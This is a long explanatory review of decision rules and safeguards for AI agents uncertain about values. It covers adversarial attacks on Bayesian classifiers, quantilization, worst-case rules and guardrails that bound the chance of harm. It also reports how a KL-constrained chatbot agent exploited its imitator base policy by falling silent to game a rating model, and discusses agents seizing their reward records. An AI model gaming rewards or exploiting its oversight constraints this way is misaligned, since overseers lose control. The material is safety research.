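Options with no realistic chance of winning should not be counted. The agent can draw an error bar around each option's value, drop the options whose bars lie entirely below the leading option's bar, and recalculate the discount for the number left. If the agent repeats this, the number of options soon stops changing.

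To do all this, the agent must know how large its errors are, how heavy their tails are and how much different options share them. If it thinks its errors are half as large as they are, it subtracts half as much as it should. Shared errors are especially hard to account for when the agent can adjust a plan continuously. Neighbouring plans have nearly the same error, so infinitely many plans don't give the agent infinitely many independent chances to go wrong. But the agent can't just count the independent sources of error either. Suppose each plan's error is a weighted combination of 100 independent errors, with weights the agent can choose freely. If every plan's error has a standard deviation of 1, the most overrated plan will be off by about 10, whereas the most overrated of 100 independent plans would be off by about 2.5.

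An ideal Bayesian would not adjust its estimates for the number of options, because they already allow for noise. An agent that doesn't know how true values vary can use the number of options instead, but it may discount too much. Suppose 40 options have true values and errors that both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest computed value has a computed value of 3.1 and a true value of 1.5, but subtracting 2 standard deviations to account for the number of options leaves only 1.1.

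### Opponents and randomised choice

In these examples, the agent's behavior doesn't affect which options it misjudges. If it grossly overrates one option in a million, a search of 1,000 options will include that option about once in a thousand searches. But an opponent who knows how the agent chooses can put that option on the list every time.

Suppose an agent must drive a vehicle down one of two roads, and an opponent has one mine to place. On the gravel road the mine goes off 90% of the time, and on the muddy road 30%. If the agent had good probabilities for where the mine is, it could take the road with the lower expected risk. But if the opponent can predict the agent's choice, he will mine whichever road it chooses. The best fixed choice is then the muddy road, with a risk of 30%.

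The agent can do better by choosing at random. If it takes the gravel with probability 1/4, a mine there gives a risk of 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5%, and a mine on the muddy road gives 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5%. The opponent can't raise the risk even if it knows these odds. This is why *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that overcoming adversarial Goodhart seems to require randomised choice, which the simple appeal to Bayesian uncertainty leaves out.

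A defender can reply that a good prior already includes the opponent. An agent that knows the opponent can predict its decisions but not its random draws will calculate a risk of 90% for always taking the gravel, 30% for always taking the mud and 22.5% for randomising. It will randomise to maximise expected utility. Demski accepts that such reasoning is more or less within Bayesian thought.

The reply works only if the agent models what the opponent can predict. Suppose it thinks the mine is on the gravel with probability 1/4, whatever it decides. Both roads then have a risk of 22.5%, so it sees no reason to randomise. If it always takes the mud and the opponent notices, the risk rises to 30%, even if the agent's probabilities accurately described where the opponent used to put his mines. An agent that doesn't know what its opponent can predict could instead plan for the worst placement,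 which is close to following a worst-case rule.

Demski also finds quantilization promising. A quantilizing agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm that cannot be negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If ordinary human actions cause a disaster once in a million times, drawing from the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 times, however wrong the utility estimates are. The bound requires a safe base distribution and an opponent who cannot react to the draw. The agent also loses most of the benefit of unusual plans. Demski likes that greater certainty about the utility function justifies a smaller q, and so harder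 optimisation. He suspects that uncertainty justifies only a limited amount of optimisation unless it is perfectly accurate, though he allows that this may be wrong.

### Attacks on Bayesian neural networks

Researchers can test a posterior against an opponent by attacking an image classifier with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of networks sampled from its posterior. One might expect these networks to disagree about altered images, which would warn the user.

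Early results were encouraging. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, studied attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the classifier's error fastest. They assumed that the networks are infinitely wide and fit the data perfectly, and that real images are only a thin slice of all possible images. For every such network that an attacker could fool by moving an image off this slice, another fits the data equally well but has a gradient pointing the opposite way. Under their assumptions, the two gradients cancel in the posterior average, leaving the attacker none to follow. Their experiments with finite networks seemed to support this.

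In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the public code behind these experiments and an earlier version of them. The attack averaged the gradients of the sampled networks, when it should have used the gradient for their average prediction. Numerical overflow had also set many gradients to zero, and the code applied one step of the calculation twice. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits under attack, before and after Feng and colleagues fixed these faults. Variational inference, the second method, fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

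| How the network approximated its posterior | Attack | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Posterior sampling | 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The networks had seemed robust because the attack was flawed. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory for infinitely wide networks, but they don't think it explains what happens in real ones.

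They then ran their own tests of four approximation methods on digits, clothing and small colour photographs. On digits, the 40-step attack cut the accuracy of a network trained with posterior sampling from 99.3% to 0.6%, and that of an ordinary network from 99.3% to 1.1%. Averaging over a posterior made no significant difference.

The uncertainty estimates did not reliably expose the attacks either. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and altered images in equal parts, let each network reject the images it was least sure about, and averaged its accuracy over different rejection rates. Random rejection would score about 50%, and rejecting all the clean images first would score about 12.5%. Under an attack aimed at both accuracy and uncertainty, three of the methods scored between 18% and 27% on digits, so they were mostly rejecting the wrong images. Posterior sampling, the closest to exact updating,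 scored 60% on digits but only 41% on clothing, so a better approximation helped but was not enough.

Other favourable results depend on whether the attacker was searching for the Bayesian network's own errors. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found that a Bayesian network was much more robust, but against attacks designed for a non-Bayesian network. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) re-examined Bayesian networks trained on adversarial examples and found no strong evidence that they were more robust than ordinary ones once the attack allowed for their randomness. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) still lists Bayesian networks as less sensitive to attack.

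More recent attacks target the uncertainty itself. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, imagine a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency, which uses a small Bayesian network to predict quality. The network gave the wine almost no chance of a quality above 7.5 based on the true measurements, but more than a 90% chance based on the altered ones. In attacks on the wine's predicted market value, the attacker did almost as well without knowing the network's design, and somewhat worse with only a third of the training data.

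In another test, they altered digits to make a classifier unsure and altered letters, which it had never seen, to make it confident. Moderate changes nearly removed the difference in uncertainty between the two, although false confidence was harder to create than false doubt. An opponent can also tamper with the data before the agent learns from them. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) reports attacks on a linear regression that could make its posterior more or less certain.

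Arce and colleagues have also tried the Bayesian reply of including the attacker in the model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes the attacker as a probability distribution over altered inputs. A defender can use this distribution to train the network, or to infer which original images might have produced a suspicious one. The table gives accuracy on digits under attacks of one fixed strength.

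| Defence | Unaltered images | Under a 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Conventional training on attacked images | 87% | 14% |
| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Training on attacks from a second network | 96% | 60% |
| Working backwards to the original image | 89% | 81% |

Modelling the attacker clearly helps, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the conventional defence trained only on one-step attacks, while the mixture included attacks like the one in the test. The network that trained against a second network reached 60% without assuming any fixed type of attack. Working backwards gave the best result under attack, but it requires storing the whole training set and calculating how likely the attacker was to produce the image from each example. For many realistic attacks, nobody can write that probability down. All these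 figures come from known attacks, and the corrected results above show how much can change when someone designs a better one.

### Optimisers held close to an imitator

A search can exploit errors in a posterior even when no opponent put them there. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) studies a common safeguard in training chatbots by reinforcement learning. The agent maximises a reward but has to stay close to a base policy, a model that predicts what people would write or do.

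The usual measure of closeness to the base policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it is the average evidence an observer gets from the agent's behaviour that the agent, and not the base policy, was acting. If an agent always behaves in some way that has probability b under the base policy, the divergence is at least log(1/b), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A limit of 10 nats on the total divergence therefore allows the agent to always behave in a way that the base policy would only about once in 22,000 times. No finite limit allows the agent to do something the base policy would never do.

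This protection is strong when the base policy is the trusted person, but in practice the base policy is an imitation of that person. A Bayesian imitator that has never seen a situation must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it lacks the data to rule them out. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that matches the imitator exactly will take that action equally often, so its divergence is zero from the imitator but infinite from the person.

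Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser can easily exploit this leftover probability. Their imitator assigns a prior to every computable hypothesis about the person, with higher priors for shorter programs. Given any hypothesis that predicts the person well and an event that has never happened, another program makes the same predictions until the event, then predicts that the person will pursue high reward. If this change adds 20 bits, the new program's prior is at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, of the original's.

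Both hypotheses have predicted everything so far equally well, so the data cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. The imitator therefore still assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to the hypothesis that the person will start maximising reward once the event occurs. The agent can wait for the event and then follow that hypothesis, for a total penalty of at most about 20 bits (14 nats), however long it continues.

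Showing the imitator more human behaviour affects the bound only indirectly, by ruling out simple events as triggers once they have happened. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so collecting more data is a very slow way to make a larger budget safe.

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model released in 2023. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's base policy was also Mixtral, and its KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation.

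With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the rating model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agents used much of their budget early on to establish the silence, and continuing it used almost none. With 10 nats, they stayed silent only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from human behaviour than their budget suggested.

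GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained base model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and to those of the 10-nat agents in 85%. The effect did not weaken in longer conversations. At 20 nats, a larger share of the teacher's replies was empty, even though the same budget had to cover more text.

The experiment supports part of the theory. Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian, and the trained agent was a rude teacher but did nothing catastrophic. Its silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple. The experiment also used only a few training runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat agent that had learned to get less reward than the others.

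One proposal is to change the imitator so that it keeps only the hypotheses with enough posterior weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, instead of averaging them. If one of these hypotheses gives silence a probability of 2% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero, and the agent can't choose silence under any finite budget. As long as the imitator keeps the true description of the person among its hypotheses, the constraint is at least as strict as one based on the person.

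The probabilities now add up to less than one wherever the hypotheses disagree, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. This design again requires realizability. Cohen and colleagues could not test it because nobody knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently enough to be practical. An ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

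## Worst-case rules in place of averaging

The robot in Lavaland planned for the worst reward function it had sampled, and the imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns. Both designs replace an average with a worst case. Decision theorists have several such rules, which can lead to different plans even when applied to the same figures.

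Suppose an agent has three plans and three value hypotheses. It gives the first hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

| Plan | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 | Value under hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that maximises expected utility picks the bold plan, which averages 9. Under maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, the agent ignores the probabilities and picks the plan with the highest worst result. This is the safe plan, whose worst result is 5, compared with 0 and 3 for the other two.

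Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also uses no probabilities. For each hypothesis, the agent calculates how far each plan falls short of the best one. The bold plan falls short by 0, 2 and 5, the mixed plan by 4, 0 and 2, and the safe plan by 9, 5 and 0. The agent picks the mixed plan because its largest shortfall, 4, is the smallest of the three.

### Ellsberg's urn

Other rules keep probabilities but use more than one set of them. They are motivated by a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

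No probabilities fit both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, because both of its options pay out on yellow. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. But people can explain their choices. They know that red has a chance of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a chance of 2/3, while black alone could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. They are avoiding ambiguity, which is uncertainty they cannot express as a single probability distribution.

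In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that reasonable people may choose this way deliberately. He tried such bets on leading theorists, and several, including Savage, kept their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave a rule that fits these choices. The agent has a set of priors and picks the option whose lowest expected utility across them is highest. With a prize of 10, a bet on red is worth 3.3 and a bet on black 0, while a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 6.7 and a bet on "red or yellow" 3.3.

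They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if following this rule. One of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires that if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either one. In the urn example, splitting the stake between black and yellow pays 5 with a known probability of 2/3, which removes the ambiguity of either bet alone.

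The same rule works for value hypotheses. Suppose the agent is sure that the first hypothesis is twice as probable as the second, but would accept any probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for the third. Every plan except the safe one has its lowest expected value when the third hypothesis has probability 1/2. At that probability the mixed plan is worth 6.5 and the bold plan 6, so the agent picks the mixed plan. If the range extends to 3/4, it picks the safe plan. If the set includes every possible prior, the rule becomes maximin.

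Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a more gradual rule. The agent assigns probabilities to the priors themselves, calculates an option's expected utility under each prior, applies a function φ to each result, and averages the outputs using those probabilities. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, a loss under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another.

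One advantage of the smooth rule is that it separates what the agent believes from how cautious it is. In the maxmin rule, by contrast, a larger set of priors could reflect less information, more dislike of ambiguity, or both, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the smooth rule from different axioms and studied the special case where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. An agent learning values cannot always believe this, since different values can produce the same behaviour.

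Each value hypothesis in the table of plans can serve as a prior. A common choice of φ is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a higher α means more caution. The agent picks the bold plan when α is 0.01, the mixed plan when it is 0.1 and the safe plan when it is 1. As α goes to infinity, the rule approaches the maxmin rule over the same hypotheses.

### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Demski's rule raises each utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, which makes it a weighted form of the Nash product. John Nash used the unweighted product to solve bargaining problems, measuring each party's gain relative to what it would get without a deal. Under Demski's rule, the bold plan scores 0 because it is worth nothing under the third hypothesis, and the agent picks the mixed plan.

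A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* mentioned another alternative to averaging, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliament. Each hypothesis gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate. The outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose the agent would then pick a delegate at random and carry out that delegate's favourite plan. This random choice has an expected value of 10.75 under the first hypothesis, 7.75 under the second and 2 under the third. All the delegates would prefer a lottery that gives the mixed plan with probability 3/4 and the bold plan with probability 1/4, which has expected values of 11, 9.5 and 2.25.

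The next table gives each plan's score under the other rules. For smooth ambiguity aversion, the score is the guaranteed value that the agent would consider as good as the plan.

| Rule | Bold | Mixed | Safe | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 9 | 8.25 | 5 | Bold |
| Maximin | 0 | 3 | 5 | Safe |
| Maxmin expected utility (third hypothesis at 1/4 to 1/2) | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | Mixed |
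| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 5 | 4 | 9 | Mixed |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion (α = 0.1) | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5 | Mixed |
| Nash product | 0 | 7.4 | 5 | Mixed |

### What the rules need

Worst-case rules still face the problem of comparing units across hypotheses. If the third hypothesis used a unit a fifth as large, the plans would be worth 0, 15 and 25 under it. The maximin agent would then switch from the safe plan to the mixed one, and the minimax-regret agent from the mixed plan to the safe one.

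Maximin also needs a common zero point. Adding 10 to every value under the third hypothesis changes no regrets, but it makes the worst results 8, 10 and 5, so the maximin agent picks the mixed plan. The same addition makes an agent that uses the Nash product pick the bold plan. One natural zero point is the outcome if the agent does nothing. A parliament needs neither a common unit nor a common zero, because each delegate judges lotteries by only one hypothesis. But someone has to choose what happens when the delegates fail to agree.

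A maximin agent's choice depends on which hypotheses its designers include, however improbable. Suppose they add a fourth with a probability of one in a billion, under which the bold plan is worth −998, the mixed plan −999 and the safe plan −1,000. Each plan's expected utility falls by only about a millionth of a point. But every plan's worst result now comes from the new hypothesis, so the maximin agent switches to the bold plan. If the new hypothesis instead made every action catastrophic and inaction harmless, the agent would do nothing.

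This fourth hypothesis has no effect on the minimax-regret agent, because the plans differ by at most 2 points under it. A hypothesis under which the plans differed enormously would determine the agent's choice, however improbable that hypothesis was. The choice also depends on which plans are available. If the agent is offered a fourth plan worth 17 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the others, the mixed plan's largest regret rises to 7 while the bold plan's stays at 5. The agent then switches to the bold plan, even though it never picks the new one.

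### Armstrong's average and minimum

Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that an agent should average, and that designers should build their reasons for caution into what it averages. His agent knows all the variables but not which ones matter. He sorts them into three groups. Linear variables add value roughly in proportion to their amount. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, make the linear ones worthless if they fail. Variables in the third group, such as measures of suffering, are disastrous if they go negative.

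The groups contain N₁, N₂ and N₃ variables, of which n₁, n₂ and n₃ really matter. An assignment σ is one guess about which variables these are. A commenter listed several slips in the post's formulas. With those corrected, the utility under an assignment is

U_σ = (Σ v) × H − Σ e^(−w).

The first sum covers the linear variables v that matter under σ, and the last covers the disaster variables w that matter. H is 1 if every necessary variable that matters is above 0, and 0 otherwise. A disaster variable subtracts 1 point at 0 and about 22,000 points at −10.

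To get the average, suppose all assignments are equally probable. Each linear variable matters in a share n₁/N₁ of them, and each disaster variable in a share n₃/N₃. If k necessary variables have failed, the share of assignments in which none of those k matters is

S = C(N₂ − k, n₂) / C(N₂, n₂),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. The average utility is therefore

U = S × (n₁/N₁) × Σ v − (n₃/N₃) × Σ e^(−w),

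where the sums now cover all the linear and all the disaster variables. With one failure, S is 1 − n₂/N₂.

The cautious alternative is to maximise μ, the minimum of U_σ over all assignments. As long as the linear variables are positive, μ is the sum of the n₁ lowest linear variables, multiplied by 0 if any necessary variable has failed, minus the n₃ largest disaster costs.

Armstrong compares averaging with the worst-case rule for each group of variables. For linear variables he prefers averaging, because by assumption people are willing to trade one against another. Suppose only one of two linear variables matters, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent using the worst-case rule would choose 5 of each over 4 of one and 100 of the other, even though the first option averages 5 and the second averages 52.

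The two rules behave similarly for disaster variables, since a single bad failure subtracts e^(−w) from the minimiser's objective and n₃/N₃ times as much from the averager's. Armstrong expects moderate errors in shares like n₃/N₃ to do little harm. If the designers make the share ten times too small, the agent lets a disaster variable fall only about 2.3 lower than it should, because e^2.3 is about 10.

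Minimising and averaging differ most clearly in how they treat variables that may be necessary. The minimiser treats every such variable as if it certainly mattered. In Armstrong's extreme example, there are 10²⁴ of these variables and only one matters, so the minimiser will not risk any of them, while the averager treats losing one as losing 1/10²⁴ of the linear value.

In his most serious case, a necessary variable has already failed. Suppose there are 100 necessary variables, only one of which matters, the linear variables all matter and add up to 1,000, and no disaster variables are at stake. The average utility is 990. The minimum is 0, because the broken variable could be the one that matters, and nothing the agent does with the linear variables can raise that minimum. The agent can attempt a repair that has a one-in-a-million chance of success and would reduce the linear total from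 1,000 to 1. The minimiser accepts, because its expected score rises from 0 to 0.000001. The averager's score would fall from 990 to about 0.99, so it refuses.

This objection is strong against a strict minimum, but it doesn't apply to every cautious rule. If the broken variable doesn't matter, taking the gamble has a regret of 999, while refusing it never has a regret above 0.000001. A minimax-regret agent therefore refuses. A maxmin agent also refuses if all its priors give the broken variable at most an even chance of mattering, because keeping what it has is then worth at least 500.

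### Whether every reason for caution fits into an average

Armstrong draws a general thesis from this comparison, though he says he has not fully proved it. If designers think a minimum would be safer, they should have a reason, and they can use that reason to improve the average. They should ask how bad the problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it. Even a theorem that limits the damage a minimiser can do would help them design a better average.

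He admits his comparison is somewhat unfair, since he built the average carefully and then took a crude minimum over the same functions. Someone could take a minimum over functions that include the right trade-offs, but he thinks this would amount to building the average. He also allows that a minimum might be safer in practice if designers tend to make mistakes when they try to be clever.

The averaging agent in Armstrong's model is less cautious than it may sound. Suppose that only one of 100 variables is truly necessary, that the agent doesn't know which, and that each variable it sacrifices raises the linear total by 5%. Sacrificing 79 of them raises its expected utility almost tenfold, but there is a 79% chance that this destroys the variable on which everything else depends. Armstrong could answer, as he did about fragile value, that if people find this appalling, the designers have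 left out something they know.

Some cautious rules fit the thesis because they are themselves averages. Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing an average of log utilities. When an agent knows what each plan will lead to, the smooth rule with value hypotheses as priors averages the utilities after φ has curved them. An averager can even match the maximin choice in the table of plans if it is certain of the third hypothesis.

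However, no single average can reproduce every choice that worst-case rules make. The minimax-regret agent switched its preference between the bold and mixed plans when a new plan became available, which no fixed utility function allows. The typical choices in Ellsberg's pair of bets also don't fit any single assignment of probabilities, unless the agent counts facing ambiguity as part of the outcome. A defender of averaging can treat both patterns as mistakes, but then the thesis covers only the reasons for caution that an averager already accepts as good.

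The thesis also requires designers to state their reason as probabilities and trade-offs. They may know that they want a cautious agent but not whether α should be 0.01 or 1, and in the table of plans the value of α determines whether the agent chooses the bold plan or the safe one. Armstrong acknowledges that designers may not know all the trade-offs.

Gilboa and Marinacci argue in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011) that choosing one prior in such a case can be less rational than admitting ignorance. In their example, John and Lisa each look up their ten-year risk of heart disease on five websites. John's estimates range from 25% to 53% and Lisa's from 11% to 27%, even though the estimates are based on many past cases. For unique events, people may know too much to treat the possibilities as equally likely but too little to settle on one distribution.

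Something similar can happen in Armstrong's model. Suppose designers know only that either 1 or 50 of the 100 necessary variables matter. If 1 matters, the averager should sacrifice a necessary variable when doing so raises the linear total by just over 1%. If 50 matter, the total would have to more than double. With even odds, the threshold is about 34%, but the designers may have no reason to choose even odds.

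A worst-case rule still requires this choice. The strict minimiser refuses however large the gain, as if all 100 variables mattered. A maxmin agent needs a set of priors, and someone has to decide which priors to include. If Lisa plans for 27% because one website gave that figure, she would have planned for 35% had another site published it. Using a set lets designers avoid a falsely precise central estimate, but the agent's choice may then depend on the most extreme priors in the set.

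There is a better reason to plan for the worst when the agent faces an opponent. A commenter on Armstrong's post used the landmine problem to ask whether an agent with a hidden enemy needs something like the minimum that Armstrong rejects. Suppose an opponent owns Ellsberg's urn and can choose the mix after hearing the bet. Black then wins with probability 0, red with probability 1/3, "black or yellow" with probability 2/3, and "red or yellow" with probability 1/3. Someone who maximises expected utility against this opponent will make both of Ellsberg's choices.

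Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, think that people learn such caution where others can manipulate the odds and then misapply it in experiments where nobody can. As with the landmines, an average can include such an opponent. Armstrong's minimum is taken over possible human values, which an opponent usually cannot choose after seeing the agent's plan, so an agent can plan for the worst opponent without assuming the worst about those values.

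### Changing its mind halfway

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection to ambiguity aversion concerns decisions over time. Suppose a maxmin agent will win 10 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. If it isn't, the agent will learn this and then bet on red or black for the same prize. Beforehand, the agent wants to bet on black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3, while "red or yellow" could have a chance as low as 1/3.

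Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every prior in its set, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so it switches to red. In advance, it would have paid up to 3.3 to prevent this switch. Such an agent may therefore not carry out the plan its supervisors approved.

The agent can avoid switching by sticking to its original plan, but then its choice depends on payoffs that are no longer possible. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost example, the agent first decides whether to pay for the prize on yellow. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't, although any payment is already spent and the same two bets remain in both cases.

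Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that this is a trade-off and not a proof of irrationality. An agent cannot, at the same time, be free to take any attitude to ambiguity, choose only by what can still happen, and always carry out the plan it judged best in advance. An expected-utility maximiser can do the last two because it obeys the sure-thing principle, which the typical choices in Ellsberg's example violate. Siniscalchi thinks someone may reasonably give up one of the three. An agent that foresees it will abandon its plan can allow for this in advance, though it may then refuse free information.

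According to Siniscalchi, the most popular approach in applications restricts the attitudes to ambiguity that an agent can have. In the urn, one way to do this is to let the set of priors combine any probability of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with any probability from 1/3 to 1 that a ball is red if it isn't yellow. The agent then no longer switches, but its set includes a prior under which every ball is red, although it knows that only 30 are. "Black or yellow" therefore has a worst-case chance of 0, so the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start and no longer makes one of the two choices that the rule was meant to explain.

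## Conservative agents with proven guarantees

An agent that plans for the worst case over a set of hypotheses can form that set by keeping the hypotheses with the highest posterior probability. Researchers have proved that some agents built this way avoid certain disasters if the truth is among their hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism relies on a weaker assumption, because its hypotheses only have to place correct limits on what can happen.

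### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has a large set of world-models that each predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent can also ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose an action.

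At each step, the agent updates the probabilities of its world-models. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If three models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, an agent with β = 0.95 considers the first two, and one with β = 0.99 considers all three.

Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it learns about new actions from the mentor. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It asks when this reward exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin, or when all its plans have a worst-case value of zero.

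Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's chance of asking the mentor for help falls to zero over time, and that its expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. Sometimes the agent does better. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, however high β is.

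### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the agent seizing the computer that records its reward. A doomsday model is identical to the true world-model except that all rewards are zero forever once E happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio c of their probabilities.

The true model is unlikely to lose much of its own probability. The chance that its posterior ever falls to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k. If β is close enough to 1, the doomsday model will therefore probably stay among the models the agent plans for. Any plan that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. If w is the prior probability of the true model, the chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time by an action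 of its own is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

The hypothesis here gives the agent a reason not to cause the event. Cohen and colleagues' later argument about Bayesian imitators uses a similar hypothesis, but one that allows the agent to misbehave.

The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but they have to choose β. Suppose w and c are both one in a thousand. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the designers need 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred million. At β = 0.99, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor for a long time first might greatly raise the agent's probability for the true model. If it rose to 0.9, 1 − β could be about one in 110,000. More watching would not raise c, because the two models agree about everything that has happened.

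The theorem also requires realizability. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the class is large enough, such as one containing every world a computer program can simulate. The doomsday model must also be in the class, so a program must be able to recognise E within the class's limits on time and memory.

The agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not be the first to try a new cure. It may try the cure after the mentor has done so and the rewards have continued, because that evidence refutes the doomsday model. The theorem does not cover catastrophes that the mentor causes.

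### Bounding the probability of harm

A guardrail can apply similar caution to an agent that is not itself cautious. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the majority can outweigh the member who correctly foresees harm. If it adopts the most alarming forecast, it will never underestimate the risk, but one implausible theory can block every action. They therefore look for a theory that is both alarming and plausible.

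Their simpler method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and the guardrail uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and predicts a 5% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts 90%. The products are 0.03 and 0.09, so the guardrail uses the rival's 90% prediction. If further evidence lowers the rival's posterior to 0.02, its product falls to 0.018 and the guardrail uses the true theory's 5% prediction.

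Once the true theory is the most probable, this method cannot underestimate the risk. Every other theory then has a lower posterior, so its product of posterior and predicted harm can match or exceed the true theory's only if it predicts at least as much harm. The true theory will eventually become the most probable and stay so if its prior is above zero and the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

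The theorem doesn't specify when its guarantee takes effect. Early on, the true theory might have a posterior of 0.1 and predict a 90% chance of harm, while a false one has a posterior of 0.8 and predicts 20%. Multiplying each posterior by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.09 for the true theory and 0.16 for the false one, so the guardrail would use the false theory's estimate of 20%.

An agent's observations are usually not independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

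true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept,

at every step and for every action. The proof uses the same fact about the true model's posterior as Cohen and Hutter's theorem.

### The exploding slot machine

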